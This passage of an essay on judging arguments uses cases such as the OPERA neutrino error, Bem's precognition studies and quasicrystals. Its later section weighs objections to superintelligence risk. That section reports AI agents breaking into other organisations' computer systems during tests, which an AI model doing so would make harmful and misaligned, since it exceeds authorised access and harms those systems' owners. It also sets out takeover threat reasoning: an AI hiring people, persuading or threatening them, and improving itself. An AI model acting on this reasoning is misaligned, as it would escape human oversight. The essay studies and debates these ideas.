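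The students had to judge whether a conclusion followed, but the brain-copy dispute is mostly about whether the premises are true, and the experiment doesn't measure how well people judge that. The students were also told to accept every premise, whereas disbelief in a conclusion can be a good reason to doubt one (the Moorean shift). Cruz, Hayes and colleagues argue in *What remains of "belief bias" once we generalise logic to probabilities?* that theories that treat reasoning as a matter of probability don't need a sharp contrast between logic and belief. So a listener who trusts premise 3 less because of where it leads need not be making a mistake. But if that disbelief leads the listener to search the premises and find a flaw, it would be a mistake to count the flaw and the original disbelief as two independent reasons.

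A partial remedy is to consider the premises before the conclusion. According to *Belief Bias, Logical Reasoning and Presentation Order on the Syllogistic Evaluation Task*, belief influenced students in the 1983 experiment mainly when they referred to the conclusion first in explaining their reasoning, and their logic was better when they referred to the premises first. This is only a correlation, since careful reasoners may simply prefer to begin with the premises, but the remedy is easy to try. The speaker could ask a microscopist how likely it is that anyone will image a whole human brain in fine detail by 2140, and mention the copies, the jobs and the million duplicate accountants only after the microscopist has written down a number.

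## Rejecting a conclusion before the flaw is found

A listener can check every premise of an argument, find nothing wrong, and still think the conclusion is false. The listener can then honestly say only that something seems wrong, without being able to say what. Scientists sometimes respond this way to each other's results, and because they usually later find out who was right, their disputes help show when the response is reasonable. The doubters had good grounds in two of the three cases below, but in the third they were wrong about a discovery that later won a Nobel Prize.

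### Neutrinos that seemed to outrun light

In September 2011, physicists at OPERA, an underground experiment at Gran Sasso in Italy, announced that they had timed neutrinos travelling faster than light. Neutrinos are tiny particles that pass easily through rock. CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, was sending a beam of them to OPERA through 730 km of the Earth's crust, a distance light would cover in about 2.4 milliseconds. *Measurement of the neutrino velocity with the OPERA detector* (Adam, Agafonova and colleagues, 2011) reported that the neutrinos arrived 60.7 nanoseconds (billionths of a second) earlier than light would have, as if the trip were 18 metres shorter.

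The physicists knew the distance to within 20 centimetres, linked the clocks at the two ends by satellite, had Swiss and German metrology institutes check the link, and used more than 16,000 neutrino events. The result was six times its estimated uncertainty. If that estimate was right, chance alone would produce a gap that large in about two of every billion experiments. They had looked for an error and found none, but they did not claim to have refuted Einstein, and they wanted other physicists to look for an error too.

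Most physicists expected an error to turn up. Jim Al-Khalili told the Science Media Centre that a mistake in the data was far more likely than a failure of relativity, and promised to eat his boxer shorts on live television if the result held up. Physicists had specific reasons for their disbelief, which made it more than a smell test. Relativity had survived a century of tests, and in 1987 neutrinos from an exploding star had reached Earth at roughly the same time as its light. The astrophysicist Martin Rees told Scientific American that they would have arrived four years before the light if they had travelled at the speed OPERA claimed.

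The supernova's neutrinos had less than a thousandth of the energy of CERN's, which left open the possibility that only more energetic neutrinos break the limit. In *New Constraints on Neutrino Velocities*, Cohen and Glashow (2011) calculated that neutrinos moving as fast as OPERA claimed, at OPERA's energies, would repeatedly emit electron-positron pairs, losing about three-quarters of their energy each time. Hardly any could reach Italy with more than 12.5 GeV (a unit of particle energy), although the beam's average was 17.5 GeV.

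In Drescher's terms, Cohen and Glashow had countered the claim without invalidating it. They had a strong argument that the neutrinos were not faster than light, but it did not indicate what had gone wrong with the measurement. *Challenges Confronting Superluminal Neutrino Models* (2011) objects that a theoretical argument cannot disprove an experiment, and that only another group's failure to repeat it can. That is a sensible rule for closing a dispute, but someone deciding what to believe in the meantime can still use theory to judge whether faster-than-light neutrinos or a measurement error is more likely.

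Some people suspected that physicists were protecting the establishment, but Strassler (2011) denied this in *Why Scepticism in Science Isn't Just Politics*. A comparison in Discover's *Faster Than Light Neutrinos* supports him. Astronomers reported in 1998 that the expansion of the universe is accelerating. The result was surprising, but most cosmologists accepted it fairly quickly because they had a simple model that allowed it and it solved other puzzles, such as the age of the universe.

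### The loose cable

One possible source of error was the length of CERN's pulses. Each lasted 10.5 microseconds, over 170 times as long as the gap OPERA had measured, so nobody could tell when a particular neutrino had set out. That autumn CERN sent pulses of about 3 nanoseconds instead, and the neutrinos still seemed to arrive early. Al-Khalili said he was not yet ready to concede, because the repeat had ruled out only some of the possible errors.

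In December the OPERA team began rechecking the 8.3 km optical fibre that carried the time signal from the surface to the underground clock. The signal was taking 73 nanoseconds longer than it had in 2006 and 2007. By mid-February 2012 the team had traced the delay to a badly connected cable that let through too little light, so the electronics at the far end responded late and made the neutrinos appear early. The team also found that an oscillator in the clock was running slightly fast. The two faults pushed the result in opposite directions, according to the February announcement reproduced in Physics Today's *CERN issues statement about OPERA neutrino result* (2012).

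The later version of the paper by Adam and colleagues dates the fault using particles from cosmic rays that crossed both OPERA and another detector 160 metres away. The time difference between the two detectors shifted by about 73 nanoseconds around August 2008 and shifted back in December 2011, so the cable had been affecting the clock throughout the measurements.

Antonello, Aprili and colleagues (2012), in *Measurement of the neutrino velocity with the ICARUS detector*, timed seven neutrinos from the short pulses and found an average difference of 0.3 nanoseconds from light's travel time, well within their uncertainty. They had also looked for the electron-positron pairs that Cohen and Glashow predicted and found none. By June, four experiments, including OPERA, had measured a speed consistent with that of light, according to CERN's *OPERA experiment reports anomaly in flight time of neutrinos*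 (2012).

### Precognition and ordinary psychology

Earlier in 2011, the social psychologist Daryl Bem had published "Feeling the Future", a report of nine experiments that seemed to show people sensing events before they happened. In one, students guessed which of two curtains on a screen hid a picture, and a computer chose the picture's position at random only after they guessed. According to Replication Index's *Why the Journal of Personality and Social Psychology Should Retract Article* (2018), the average effect was about a fifth of a standard deviation, and eight of the nine experiments gave statistically significant results.

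By the usual standard, an experiment on an effect that doesn't exist has a 5% chance of giving a significant result. The chance that exactly eight out of nine such experiments would do so is about one in three billion. As with OPERA, readers could practically rule out luck if the reported figures meant what they appeared to mean, so anyone who rejected precognition had to suspect the methods.

But Bem had adapted methods that psychologists used every day. According to Pocket's *Daryl Bem Proved ESP Is Real*, readers had to accept either that ESP was real or that psychology's standard methods were untrustworthy. LeBel and Peters (2011), in *Fearing the Future of Empirical Psychology*, took the second option and used Bem's paper as a case study of three common faults. Psychologists preferred loose variations on an earlier experiment to close repetitions of it, did too little to check that their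 measurements and procedures were sound, and misused significance tests.

One such misuse, which critics alleged in Bem's case, is *optional stopping*. Suppose a researcher tests the data after each of five equal batches of participants and stops as soon as the result is significant. With no real effect, the researcher will still find one about 14% of the time instead of 5%. (This wouldn't be enough by itself to explain Bem's paper. At 14% each, eight successes out of nine would still be roughly a one-in-a-million coincidence, so the critics needed other faults as well.)

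Critics also pointed to failed replications, but nobody found a flaw as simple as a loose cable. In *Feeling the Future (Precognition Experiments)*, an article in an encyclopedia from a society for psychical research, Roe says that the critics' objections are contested.

Critics who blamed the methods in Bem's paper could not consistently trust the same methods elsewhere, and many accepted this. Replication Index's *Social Psychologists’ (Non) Response to Bem (2011)* (2020) says that the evidence for theories in social psychology is still no better than Bem's evidence for ESP. That seems too sweeping, since some findings have survived close replication. But critics of speculative scenarios must be consistent too. A critic who says that the speaker's 0.51 is worthless because it comes from multiplying guesses can't then multiply guesses to get 0.05.

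### Quasicrystals

In 1982, Dan Shechtman was studying rapidly cooled alloys when he saw a diffraction pattern with tenfold symmetry, meaning that it looked the same after a tenth of a turn. Crystallographers thought that was impossible. They thought of a crystal as a regularly repeating arrangement of atoms, and no such arrangement can have fivefold or tenfold symmetry, for much the same reason that regular pentagons can't tile a floor without gaps.

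Popular Science's *Chemist Once Accused of ‘Quasi-Science’ Wins Nobel For Quasicrystal Discovery* (2011) reports that Shechtman's colleagues laughed and that he had to leave his research group for "bringing disgrace" on it. After Shechtman published in 1984, Linus Pauling, a chemist who had already won two Nobel Prizes, declared that there were no quasicrystals, "only quasi-scientists". Pauling also offered another explanation, according to Physics World. He suggested that Shechtman was looking at five ordinary crystals, each rotated by 72 degrees from the next, which together could imitate the forbidden symmetry.

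According to Daily Maverick, other laboratories soon reproduced the pattern, and researchers in France and Japan grew crystals large enough to confirm it with X-rays. The International Union of Crystallography broadened its definition of a crystal in 1992. In October 2011, while physicists were still arguing about OPERA, Shechtman won the Nobel Prize.

The crystallographers' mathematics was correct, but they had wrongly assumed, without stating it, that atoms can be ordered only if their arrangement repeats. The atoms in Shechtman's material were ordered without repeating, much like the tilings that the mathematician Roger Penrose had devised.

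Other researchers had seen such patterns before Shechtman but dismissed them as intermingled ordinary crystals, according to the American Ceramic Society's *With quasicrystal discover Daniel Shechtman earns Nobel Prize in chemistry*. Because they explained away the exceptions instead of counting them as evidence against the rule, the rule looked better supported than it was.

### What the doubters had to go on

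Physicists and crystallographers both believed that a well-tested theory supported them, so a critic's belief that one does isn't enough. Relativity, as physicists understand it, directly forbids what OPERA reported, and they had tested it with many kinds of equipment. Cohen and Glashow could also use established physics to predict what else OPERA's beam should have done. The rule against tenfold symmetry, however, applied only to repeating arrangements, so it conflicted with the claim only on the untested assumption that the material had one.

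Doubters in all three cases could also look for the fault by timing another pulse, repeating an experiment or growing a larger crystal. Having such tests limited how long a mistaken doubt could last, though doubters still could not know in advance who was right. Opinion began to turn in Shechtman's favour in April 1985, about five months after he published.

A listener who rejects the brain-copy scenario is worse off on both counts. No established theory forbids the copies. The objection that no economy has ever grown so fast resembles the old rule about crystals, since it generalises from the cases people have seen. Nor can anyone rerun 2150, although the listener can test some of the premises by asking engineers and neuroscientists. Such a listener may still suspect a flaw, but has less reason than the physicists did to be nearly certain of one. (Three famous cases can't show how often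 doubters are right in general.)

### Putting a number on an unseen flaw

The suspicion that an argument contains a flaw nobody has found can go into the estimate as a number. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, give a formula for it. They were writing about reports that put the risk of a catastrophe at, say, one in a billion. Such a figure is the probability of the catastrophe if the report's argument is sound, and the argument might not be. If X is the event and A is the claim that the argument is sound, then

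P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A).

P(X|A) means the probability of X if A is true. "Sound" here means that the reasoning behind the estimate contains no serious mistake. It doesn't require every premise to be true, as it would in logic, because then the copies would certainly arrive.

Suppose the report has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed and, if it is, the catastrophe has a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening. The risk is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure. OPERA's two-in-a-billion figure needs the same adjustment because it was valid only if the physicists had allowed for every source of error, and the chance of a bad connection was far higher than two in a billion.

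Ord and colleagues distinguish three places where a flaw can hide:

- *The theory.* Lord Kelvin calculated that the Earth was between 20 and 40 million years old, at a time when nobody knew that radioactivity was heating it.
- *The model.* The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo bomb expected 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because they had left out the contribution of one kind of lithium.
- *The calculation.* NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones.

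Suppose a listener thinks the brain-copy argument has an even chance of containing an unseen flaw, and that if it does, copies have only a 0.02 chance of doing much of the work by 2150. The probabilities of the speaker's four premises multiply to 0.508 before rounding, so the listener's new estimate is 0.508 × 0.5 + 0.02 × 0.5 ≈ 0.26.

Ord and colleagues say that correcting for a possible flaw in the argument hardly matters when the original estimate is moderately high. This is true of a careful scientific report with a one-in-a-thousand chance of error, but not of four guesses about the next century, where the chance of a flaw could easily be hundreds of times greater.

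The 0.02 matters as much as the even chance, but people usually overlook it. The conclusion of a flawed argument can still be likely for other reasons.

| Chance of an unseen flaw | Estimate if a flaw would leave 0.02 | Estimate if a flaw would leave 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.46 | 0.49 |
| 0.5 | 0.26 | 0.40 |
| 0.9 | 0.07 | 0.32 |

*Probing the Improbable* describes a safety argument that had a real flaw but whose conclusion was still reassuring after the flaw was fixed. Before physicists started a particle collider at Brookhaven in the United States, a safety report argued that cosmic rays had been causing similar collisions for billions of years without destroying the Earth. Five years after the collider started running, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that people could only find themselves on a planet that had survived, so the Earth's survival was weaker evidence than it seemed.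 They repaired the argument using estimates of when planets formed, and concluded that the risk was less than one in a trillion a year.

A critic can also use the formula to work out how sure of a flaw they would have to be. Suppose the conclusion would have a probability of 0.02 if the argument had a flaw, and the critic otherwise accepts the speaker's figures. To lower the conclusion's probability to 0.05, the critic must be about 94% sure that there is a flaw. If they think a flaw is as likely as not, they cannot consistently go below 0.25, however improbable they think a flaw would make the conclusion.

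### A premise missing from the list

The brain-copy argument may be flawed because it relies on an unstated fifth premise, that no cheaper machine mind arrives first. Suppose that by 2110 engineers have built a machine that thinks as well as a person without copying anyone's brain, and that it costs a tenth as much to run as a copy. The scanners would still work and the copies would still exist, but employers would use the cheaper machines.

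Checking the argument for validity would not have revealed this. Premise 4 is that employers will put the copies to work on a large scale. In the future with the cheaper machines, that premise is false, but the conclusion still follows from the premises. The mistake is in the speaker's 0.9, which looks right only to someone who imagines the copies competing with human workers.

Suppose there is an even chance that a cheaper mind arrives first. If it doesn't, premise 4 keeps its probability of 0.9. If it does, copies have perhaps a 0.1 chance of doing much of the work anyway, say because customers prefer them. The probability of premise 4 is then 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5, and the probability of the whole scenario falls to 0.28. With a 0.8 chance of a cheaper mind, it falls to 0.15. The speaker can dispute these figures, but the two sides can now discuss how likely a cheaper mind is to arrive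 first, and people who build such machines may know something about that.

A listener who had already cut the estimate to 0.26 for an unseen flaw should not now halve it again, because the missing premise may be the flaw they suspected. They should still allow for other flaws, but correcting some of those could strengthen the speaker's case. One of OPERA's two faults partly offset the other, and the speaker may similarly have overlooked an easier route to the copies.

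### Epistemic learned helplessness

Some people go further and refuse to be persuaded by arguments they can't answer. Scott Alexander defends this in Slate Star Codex's *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, which he first posted in 2013. A friend had complained that people lack the basic skill of believing arguments, but Alexander decided it would be a terrible skill for most of them to have.

As a young man he read Immanuel Velikovsky's *Ages in Chaos*, which rewrites ancient history, and found it obviously correct. Then he read the rebuttals and found them obviously correct, and then the rebuttals to the rebuttals, and so on. He stopped going back and forth after reading other cranks. Several were nearly as persuasive as Velikovsky, but their theories contradicted each other. Noah's flood couldn't be a memory of both the fall of Atlantis and a change in the Earth's orbit. He concluded that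 he was gullible about ancient history and should believe the professors.

Alexander's reasoning again relies on the likelihood ratio. If false arguments in some field convince a person as often as true ones do, being convinced has a ratio of 1 and shouldn't change how likely they think the conclusion is. Alexander himself applies the policy only to notoriously deceptive arguments in fields he knows little about. But he thinks people who would lose an argument to any clever speaker are right to refuse every belief that sounds weird, and that taking ideas seriously is the wrong strategy for 99% of people, 99% of the time.

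The most useful part of the essay is how he discovered that he was gullible, because anyone can try the same method. Before the talk on brain copies, a listener could read the best advocates of three or four incompatible forecasts for 2150. If each one seems convincing as the listener reads it, the listener shouldn't give much weight to the speaker's eloquence either.

The policy works less well for the distant future than for ancient history. Alexander tells people to keep their prior probability. In history he can take his from the professors, who have spent decades on the evidence, but no profession has a comparable record on the year 2150. He also says he would refuse to admit even the slightest possibility that a rival theory of the Bronze Age was right, which his own reasoning doesn't support. Someone who ignores an argument should stay at their prior, which might be 0.02 rather than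 zero. A person can decide not to rearrange their life around such a small probability and still want somebody to look into it.

Alexander thinks people who never learn this helplessness are more likely to become terrorists or followers of Velikovsky, but he also thinks they are the only people who can discover that something basic and unquestioned is wrong. Shechtman was one of them. He checked his pattern repeatedly and kept believing in it, while others had seen the same thing and put it aside. Nordic Life Science's *Dan Shechtman* reports that after he published, scientists began to remember structures they had not been able to classify. The policy is therefore fairly safe for most people, as long as some specialists don't follow it. If the specialists also dismissed whatever sounded weird, nobody would correct the consensus that everyone else relies on.

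### What the critic still owes

A critic who says "there must be a flaw somewhere" has not yet refuted the argument. The critic should be able to say how likely a flaw is, and how probable the conclusion would be if there were one. Without the second estimate, the person making the argument can't tell whether the critic thinks the argument is bad or thinks the future it describes won't happen. As with the Moorean shift, the critic also needs a separate reason for the suspicion, like the one Cohen and Glashow found in the energy of the supposedly faster-than-light neutrinos.

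The critic should also say what would change their mind, as Al-Khalili did with his boxer shorts, and then change it if that happens. Suppose the brain-copy argument already includes the fifth premise, and the speaker has still defended 0.51. A listener who began with an even chance of a flaw gives the argument to hostile reviewers, who would find a serious flaw 80% of the time if there were one. If they find nothing, the chance of a flaw falls from 0.5 to 0.1 ÷ 0.6 ≈ 0.17, and the listener's estimate rises from 0.26 to about 0.43. A listener who stays at 0.26 has to explain why the search was poor. That may be a fair reply, since the estimate should rise no further than 0.29 if the reviewers would catch only a fifth of serious flaws.

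## Sorting the objections in one talk about superintelligent AI

People who reject a scenario often use several kinds of objection at once. In October 2016 the web developer Maciej Cegłowski gave a talk in Zagreb attacking the idea that an AI could quickly become far more intelligent than people and then destroy them. The text on his website, *Superintelligence: The Idea That Eats Smart People* (Idle Words, 2016), makes more than twenty objections. Some rebut the idea's premises, and many are about the people who believe it.

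Matthew Graves answered them one by one in MIRI's *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence* (2017), which he wrote for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky works. (The institute's blog gives the author's name as Matthew Gray, but MIRI (2017) announced the reply in its newsletter as the first piece by a new staff writer, Matthew Graves.)

Cegłowski opens with a frightening idea that scientists could check. In 1945, before the first atomic bomb test, someone asked whether the explosion might set fire to the atmosphere. Two nitrogen nuclei can fuse and release energy, which might have kept the reaction going. Physicists at Los Alamos calculated that there was a satisfactory margin of safety. Cegłowski says they could be confident because they understood the laws of nuclear reactions fairly well. He thinks nobody understands minds well enough to do the same for AI.

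### Six premises, and two more

Cegłowski's main target is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. He fairly sets out its argument before attacking it, as six premises:

1. Thinking minds exist.
2. The brain is an ordinary, if very complicated, arrangement of matter, and electronics could in principle imitate it.
3. Minds much more intelligent than ours are possible.
4. Computers can still get a great deal smaller and faster.
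5. An artificial mind would work at the speed of electronics, not of brains.
6. Whatever its goals were, it would want to improve itself, and would keep doing so.

Cegłowski says that anyone who accepts all six premises must expect disaster, but the six don't quite imply it, because they could all be true of a machine that improved itself within days and then only wrote poetry. The argument also needs a premise 7, that such a machine could get its way against human opposition, and a premise 8, that its goals would conflict with ours unless its designers managed to prevent it. Cegłowski describes both ideas and argues against them, but leaves them off his list. Graves thinks Cegłowski also overstates premise 6, since Bostrom claims only that self-improvement, where it is feasible, would be useful for many goals.

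To illustrate the argument, Cegłowski tells a story about a robot that tells jokes. Its designers go home for the weekend, the robot repeatedly makes itself funnier, and on Monday it tells them a joke and they die laughing. The rest of humanity soon dies too. He admits that this is a caricature and says he wants to vaccinate the audience against the idea. The story is a smell test, but Bostrom could accept most of it. He argues that a powerful enough machine is dangerous even if its only goal is to make paper clips, and the same reasoning applies to a machine whose goal is to be funny.

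### The visitors in robes

Cegłowski then imagines people in robes and beads coming to your front door to say that a UFO will visit the Earth in two years and that everyone must prepare for the "Great Upbeaming". You question them for an hour and come away utterly persuaded. But they live in a remote compound and speak in unison, and you judge from all your experience that they are a cult. Cegłowski calls questioning them the inside view and judging them to be a cult the outside view. He says that the visitors will have a brilliant argument for ignoring your instincts, but that this argument is also part of the inside view.

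He has a personal reason for distrusting arguments he can't answer. In his twenties he lived in rural Vermont and often drove home through the forest at night, listening to a radio host who interviewed conspiracy theorists. Sometimes he had to pull over under a streetlight because he was convinced a UFO was about to abduct him. He learned that he was "an incredibly persuadable person", and AI scenarios give him the same feeling, so he was delighted to find Alexander's essay on epistemic learned helplessness. He adds that many believers in superintelligence are "freakishly smart" and wonders whether they win arguments because they are right or because clever people are persuasive.

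This is a good reason for Cegłowski not to be persuaded by Bostrom's book, but it also applies to his own talk. Someone who can't tell good arguments about AI from bad ones can't be sure of his rebuttals either. An audience that finds him very funny also has reason to be careful.

### Where each objection belongs

Cegłowski gives eleven inside arguments and then ten outside ones. The table sorts eight of them by what they attack.

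| Objection | Cegłowski's point | What it attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Woolly definitions | Nobody can define intelligence, so nobody knows whether a machine could have much more of it | Premise 3 |
| Childhood | A young mind learns by dealing with people and the world, which happens at human speed | Premise 5 |
| Brain surgery | Minds are so interconnected that there may be no single part to keep improving | Premise 6 |
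| The roommate | The smartest person he ever met lay around playing *World of Warcraft* | Premise 6 |
| Stephen Hawking's cat | Hawking could not talk a cat into a carrier, and software on a server could only talk | Premise 7 |
| Complex motivations | A complex mind would probably want more from life than paper clips | Premise 8 |
| Religion 2.0 | Believers get a god, an urgent mission and several kinds of immortality | The believers |
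| Megalomania | Believers use the danger to justify taking over the world first | The believers |

None of his objections targets premises 1, 2 or 4. He says most of us can easily accept premise 2, but only about 35% of the neuroscientists in one survey mentioned earlier agreed with something close to it.

Cegłowski introduces the outside arguments by asking what sincerely believing in superintelligence turns a person into. Most of these arguments are about what the belief does to people, and they could all be correct even if the belief is true. The discovery that nuclear weapons were possible also gave ambitious people ideas. Graves similarly points out that nobody would decide how much to spend on nuclear security by judging the temperament of Leó Szilárd, a physicist who was an early advocate of the atomic bomb project.

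Several objections are hard to classify. In the "argument from Slavic pessimism", Cegłowski says that people can't even build a secure webcam, so they have no hope of writing a perfect moral code for a machine that keeps rewriting itself. This is an objection to Bostrom's remedy and doesn't show that the danger is unreal. It even supports premise 8, because designers who can't get anything right will probably get the machine's goals wrong. It might also be a reason to doubt that anyone could build the machine, but Cegłowski doesn't use it that way. Graves largely agrees with the argument and says it is a good reason to look for safety measures that don't require anyone to solve ethics or succeed on the first try.

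Cegłowski lists "simulation fever" among the outside arguments, but it is a Moorean shift. He says that people who accept superintelligence will probably also have to accept that we live in a computer simulation, which he thinks amounts to believing in magic. Graves answers that he also finds the simulation idea deeply questionable and doesn't think it bears on whether AI safety research is worthwhile. He says much the same about nanotechnology and settling the galaxy, which believers in superintelligence often accept but don't have to.

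The "string theory for programmers" objection has two parts. The criticism of the argument is that nobody can test these ideas by experiment with current technology. The criticism of the people is that those who feel confident after a long chain of abstract reasoning are "the wrong people to be running a culture".

Near the end of the talk, Cegłowski compares our understanding of the mind to seventeenth-century alchemy. The alchemists were diligent and got a lot right, but their instruments weren't precise enough, and they were obsessed with mercury because it was the only liquid metal. He expects we are just as mistaken about minds, in ways we can't yet identify. The comparison is a reason to suspect an unseen flaw and should make everyone less confident about the details, but it is less clear that it should make superintelligence seem less likely. As Cegłowski himself says, people did eventually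 learn to turn base metals into gold, and the same branch of physics let them destroy a city with two handfuls of metal.

### Answering the premise rebuttals

Graves could answer the objections to particular premises with facts about computers. In reply to the objection about Hawking's cat, he points out that software with an internet connection can trade stocks, send email, hire freelancers and rent more computers, so it could pay someone to get a cat into a carrier. People are also easier to persuade than cats, because they act on abstract ideas and can understand an offer or a threat.

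He answers the brain surgery objection by saying that this is an obvious way an AI might differ from a person. A human who invents a better neuron can't install it, but a program that finds a faster way to do its calculations can patch itself and restart. *Don't Fear the Reaper* (2017) also attacks the premise that an AI could improve itself. It uses a mathematical model of a reasoning agent to argue that there are important limits on how much the agent can improve its predictions by modifying itself. Making a program faster would not answer that objection, since the program might reach the same limits sooner.

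His reply about childhood compares one doctor's experience with a health service's records. A doctor who sees twenty patients a day, 250 days a year, for twenty years has seen 100,000. Britain's National Health Service sees about that many in 3.6 hours, so a program trained on a year of its records would have the equivalent of about fifty thousand years of medical experience. This argument works well for medicine because the records already exist. Cegłowski could reply that there is no large set of records of attempts to take over the world, and that the first machine to try would have to learn from events as slowly as people do.

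Cegłowski said that software on a server would be "lacking agency in the world" and would have to talk to people to get what it wanted. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that their AI agents had broken into other organisations' computer systems during tests, as OpenAI (August 2026) described in *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* and Anadolu Agency (July 2026) reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*. So he was wrong that such software could only talk, although a break-in is far less than overpowering humanity. His doubts about self-improvement have held up better. Anthropic (June 2026) said in *When AI builds itself* that its model Claude had written more than 80% of the code the company merged in May. In September it said that Claude was leading 26% of its AI research and development, according to Reuters (September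 2026) in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next AI models*. But Cunningham and colleagues (September 2026) found that the feedback loops were not yet self-sustaining.

Graves made his own view easier to check by listing five cruxes. He wrote that he would be much more sympathetic to Cegłowski if he stopped believing any of these:

1. An agent can become more powerful without becoming more benevolent.
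2. Other things being equal, more computing ability brings more power.
3. Computing ability can feed back into self-improvement, with doubling times closer to weeks than to years.
4. Companies have strong economic incentives to build agents that roughly maximise whatever goal they are given.
5. It would be easier to build a general problem-solver without empathy than with it.

Cegłowski's inside arguments bear on four of the five cruxes. His argument about complex motivations applies to the first, the cat to the second, brain surgery to the third and the roommate to the fourth. The third crux is a strong claim, and a company whose AI writes most of its code has not yet shown it to be true. The cult comparison doesn't bear directly on any of the five, so Graves could accept all of it without giving up a crux.

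### Does weirdness stop counting once you have heard the argument?

Graves agrees that supporters who look like cranks are evidence against an idea, but he thinks this evidence matters much less once you have heard their arguments. If one odd-looking person expects UFOs in Greenland for no good reason, and another expects human-level AI within a hundred years for good reasons, he thinks we should judge the claims by those reasons. He says many people have wrongly believed that they could fly, but anyone who bet against the Wright brothers because of that history, without looking at the engineering, was wrong.

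This assumes that the listener can tell good reasons from bad ones, which Cegłowski denies. Suppose the visitors' claim would have an even chance of being true if they wore ordinary clothes, and that people with false claims are four times as likely to wear robes as people with true ones. The robes alone lower the probability to 0.20. Three listeners then hear the argument and are convinced by it.

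| Listener | True claims that convince them | False claims that convince them | Probability, counting the robes | Probability, ignoring the robes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 99% | 1% | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| Fair judge | 90% | 30% | 0.43 | 0.75 |
| Persuadable person | 90% | 90% | 0.20 | 0.50 |

(The numbers are invented, and they assume that false claims are equally convincing with or without robes. People who go from door to door have probably learned which lines work, so a real listener might do worse.)

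Graves is right about the expert, who loses almost nothing by ignoring the robes. The persuadable person should stay at 0.20, however convincing the argument was. The fair judge should weigh both the argument and the robes, and would be far too confident after ignoring the robes. Most people who hear a talk about AI are probably somewhere between the fair judge and the persuadable person.

A listener who can't judge the argument can still use another part of Graves's reply. He says that the idea looks respectable even on the surface, and lists researchers including Stuart Russell of Berkeley and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto as examples. This is an appeal to authority, but it is the right kind of evidence for someone who has only appearances to go on. Such a listener has to weigh the professors against the people in robes whom Cegłowski describes.

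### Norman Borlaug and the two clowns

Graves also tests objections by whether they are more likely to work against a false claim than against a true one. If one clown says that 2 + 2 = 4 and another says that 2 + 2 = 5, you can dismiss both by pointing out that they are clowns. But "what you said implies that 0 = 1" works only against the second clown. The objection that they are clowns has a likelihood ratio of 1, and the objection that the claim implies 0 = 1 has a very high one.

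Graves thinks outside-view objections tend to fail this test. Suppose Norman Borlaug, the agronomist often credited with saving a billion lives by breeding high-yielding wheat, had predicted this at the start of his career. A critic could have said that hardly anyone in history had done such a thing, and would have said the same to every crank with the same ambition. Graves accepts missing every "first" in this way when experiments are cheap, presumably because someone can run the experiment and show the critic the result. He calls it a fatal flaw when experiments are expensive. Nobody can safely build an AI just to see whether it will destroy humanity.

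The example shows less than Graves wants. If 100,000 people predict that they will save a billion lives and one of them is right, the critic is correct to start with a very low probability for each of them, including Borlaug. But the critic would be wrong to ignore the harvests from Borlaug's wheat trials, which distinguished him from the other 99,999 and could have justified a higher estimate. Borlaug is also a hand-picked example, like Clarke's rockets.

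Some outside-view objections pass the test anyway. Robes, a remote compound and speaking in unison are presumably more common among people whose predictions are false, so they have a likelihood ratio above 1. Cegłowski's remark about immortality may pass too, because people will spread a belief that promises eternal life with or without good evidence. Graves replies to the comparison with religion that medicine and religion both promise to heal the sick, and you have to look at the arguments and results to learn that medicine does. That is true, but a promise of healing should still make a buyer more careful. The objection from megalomania is weaker, because power-hungry people would be interested in superintelligence if it were a real possibility, so finding them among the believers is little evidence either way.

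### What counts as an outside view

Cegłowski and Graves both use "outside view" to mean judging an idea by the people who hold it. The term originally had a narrower meaning, which was judging a problem by the statistics of similar cases. In *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts*, Kahneman and Lovallo (1993) argued that people tend to neglect those statistics and treat each problem as unique. Their example was a team Kahneman led in Israel in 1976, which was writing a high-school curriculum on judgment and decision making.

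After about a year's work, Kahneman asked everyone on the team to write down how long the rest would take. The guesses ranged from 18 to 30 months. He then asked one member, an expert on curricula, to recall other teams that had reached the same stage. Kahneman identifies him in *Beware the ‘inside view’* as Seymour Fox, a dean at the Hebrew University. Fox said that about 40% of those teams had given up, and that he couldn't think of any that had finished in less than seven years or taken more than ten. He also thought Kahneman's team was slightly below average. The team ignored the figures, carried on, and finished about eight years later.

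The guesses of 18 to 30 months came from the inside view, and Fox's figures came from the outside view. A forecaster using the outside view in this sense picks a *reference class* of similar cases and finds out what happened to them, largely ignoring the details of the case at hand. Conversable Economist's *Reference Class Forecasting* (2023) quotes Kahneman as saying that the class here was "pretty obvious", since the team was writing a new curriculum and others had done the same.

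It isn't obvious which reference class superintelligence belongs to. If the class is movements that expected the world to be transformed soon, nearly all of them were wrong, as Graves accepts. If it is dangers that physicists raised about their own work, it includes both the false alarm about igniting the atmosphere and the real danger of the atomic bomb. Someone else might choose the arrival of a more capable species and look at what happened to the less capable ones. Each class leads to a different answer, so people can choose the class that supports the answer they like. Predictions of human extinction have a further problem as a class, because nobody would be alive to record a correct one.

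In *Taboo "Outside View"* (2021), Daniel Kokotajlo, who writes forecasts about AI, complains that the term "outside view" now covers almost anything. Besides reference classes, he had heard people use it for extrapolating a trend, deferring to a survey of experts, correcting for a suspected bias, starting from an intuitive prior, and the "anti-weirdness heuristic" of doubting whatever sounds like science fiction or a doomsday cult. He listed one well-known model of when advanced AI will arrive under both the outside view and the inside view. He guessed that only about 20% of uses of the term involved a reference class.

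His main worry is that people use the good reputation of Kahneman's method to justify methods that haven't earned it. An analogy, for example, is like a reference class "but with lower standards", since it can rest on one or two loosely similar cases. Yudkowsky has suggested a test, which is that a forecaster is using an analogy if the new case differs from the old ones more than they differ from each other. Kahneman's team would pass, because it was much like the teams Fox remembered. The comparison of AI researchers to a UFO cult would fail, because the researchers have laboratories and working software, and so differ from UFO cults more than those cults differ from each other. Hanson's comparison of brain copies with the arrival of farming and industry has the same weakness, since those two changes had more in common with each other than either has with software that can do an accountant's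 job.

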